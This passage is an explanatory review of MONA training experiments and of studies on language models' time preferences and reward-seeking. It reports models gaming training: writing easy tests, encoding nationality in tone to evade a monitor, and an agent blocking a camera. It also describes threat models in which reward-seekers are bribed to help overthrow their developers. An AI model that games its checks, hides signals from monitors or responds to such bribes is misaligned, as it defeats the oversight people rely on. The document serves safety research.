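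Researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same feedback for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

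Easy tests were also correct, so it is not obvious why the MONA-trained model didn't write them too. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told Daniel Filan in an interview that the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, as a person would. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone, so the result may depend partly on this difference in scoring.

In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide whether to accept or reject it. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

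With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. A Welsh and an English applicant each earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, but the model described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and warned that the English applicant had very little left over. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply. The MONA-trained model's score hardly changed, and was about as high as possible without using nationality.

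The third task used a simple program on a grid with two boxes. Pushing a box into a hole earned 1 unit of reward, and every step subtracted 0.01. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the program could block the camera with one box and then push both in. Pushing in the second box increased the total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Programs that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera, but the MONA program did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, programs had to look further ahead to complete the task, but at some horizons they still did well without blocking the camera.

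### The cost of relying on an overseer

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user in one reply or, in the programming task, writing code that simply lists the expected answer to each test. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

A program trained with MONA may also miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo's Move 37, played in a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn. They therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could still find and correct.

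Filan thought Move 37 was a poor example, because commentators seemed to see some sense in it once AlphaGo had played it. He suggested training a go program using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal, to find out how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner expected such a program to become much better than its overseer, since people can recognise good ideas that they would not have thought of. The experiment would help settle how much MONA reduces performance.

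A MONA-trained program can act with great foresight, but much of that foresight comes from the overseer. The program may also predict the distant future itself if that helps it predict what the overseer will approve.

The source of the approval therefore matters. Farquhar and colleagues list several options. At the safest end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task. At the other end, the overseer lets the program finish, sees the real reward and scores the earlier actions accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Ngo's equivalence therefore applies fully at that end.

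Hacking can return well before that point. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based the approval for each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the copy responded to that signal. Predictions that are too accurate can also bring hacking back. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it.

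Filan pointed out that an overseer who foresees neither the hack nor its reward is safe, and so is one who foresees both and disapproves. The danger comes when the overseer foresees a good result but not the bad way in which the program will achieve it. Lindner thought this combination was unlikely when people make the predictions themselves, and that training would rarely lead a program towards it step by step. With Ngo's novel-writing program, the combination could arise if the overseer is good at predicting sales but bad at noticing propaganda.

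### Do language models prefer the present?

Researchers have also tested the time preferences of language models that nobody deliberately made short-sighted. Most of these studies adapt questions designed for people. A model's answers can reflect its aims, its reasoning ability or patterns learned from human writing.

*EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and works out the annual interest rate that best fits their answers. The model is told that it is choosing "for a user", so the rate describes its advice, which may differ from any preference of its own. To help separate impatience from poor arithmetic, a second set of questions gives the model an interest rate between 1 and 20 per cent and tests whether it can apply it. At 5 per cent, for instance, it should prefer $100 now to $104 in a year, but not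 to $106.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices to measure hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by time t is weighted by 1/(1 + kt). The discount rate k was below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. If t is in days, a reward 30 days away would keep at least 87 per cent of its weight for the models and about 72 per cent for people.

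These models looked patient, but their patience changed when they reasoned step by step. A model with 4 billion parameters became more biased towards the present, while one with 8 billion became more patient. If limited planning were the only cause of impatience, more reasoning should have made both more patient.

In a test with a deadline, the same researchers asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The main model in the study, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, still chose the larger sum 47 to 53 per cent of the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options, and raising the larger sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. Only some of the most capable models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of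 the time. Models that fail this test are reasoning poorly about means and ends, because the larger sum misses the deadline however patient the model is.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) casts more doubt on whether the questionnaires measure a preference. It gave models choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Anyone who discounts at any rate should be more willing to wait when the later sum is larger or the delay is shorter. Most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. A discount rate calculated from such answers doesn't describe a stable objective.

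Prompts can also change the answers. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models' choices after prompts that favoured the future or the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future. They also tended to favour the future when they answered as AI decision makers. These results may show only that the models follow instructions well and have learned how people expect an AI to answer.

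Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a particular pattern of activity inside Qwen3-4B, which made the model's odds of choosing a long-term answer about 3.4 times as high. The model therefore has an internal representation that can affect these choices. The experiment doesn't show that the model pursues long-term aims when nobody is asking about them.

### Rewards from far away

A language model's choice between two sums of money is weak evidence of whether it would give up reward in training to gain influence later. Safety researchers are more directly concerned with reward-seekers, systems that aim to score well in training. Training rewards them for what they do in each episode, so one might expect them to care only about reward within that episode.

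Redwood Research, in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026), questions this expectation. It considers three groups that might try to influence a reward-seeker from a distance:

- A hostile country could promise to reward the system later, or to simulate it, if it helps to overthrow its developers.
- A harmful AI that has already taken power could reward systems that helped it.
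- The developers could promise to judge the system's past actions later, with the help of a much more capable AI.

Redwood Research thinks it "worryingly likely" that such promises would influence reward-seekers, and that the available countermeasures are somewhat unreliable.

An agent that gives no weight to later rewards would ignore a promise of payment next year. But an agent that wants a high reward for today's action might not care when the reward arrives. Training may not distinguish between these two aims if every reward arrives promptly. The threat of simulation could influence even the first agent if it thinks it may already be in a simulation run by the hostile country, where helping that country might bring a reward now. Similarly, the agent with the button might already be past the thousandth step.

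Short-sighted systems may also be easy to bribe. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses a broader class of systems, which seek reward or something close to it, such as being deployed. Many of these systems would be satisfied with so little that other people or AIs could easily win them over. An agent with a δ of 0 is an extreme case, since it would let anyone change its values for a tiny reward today.

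Experiments can test whether current models seek reward at all. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, measure reward-seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs. If one version of a model believed a reward would come immediately and another believed it would come years later, a difference in their behaviour would suggest that they respond to the delay. Researchers would still have to check that both versions were equally confident of getting the reward.
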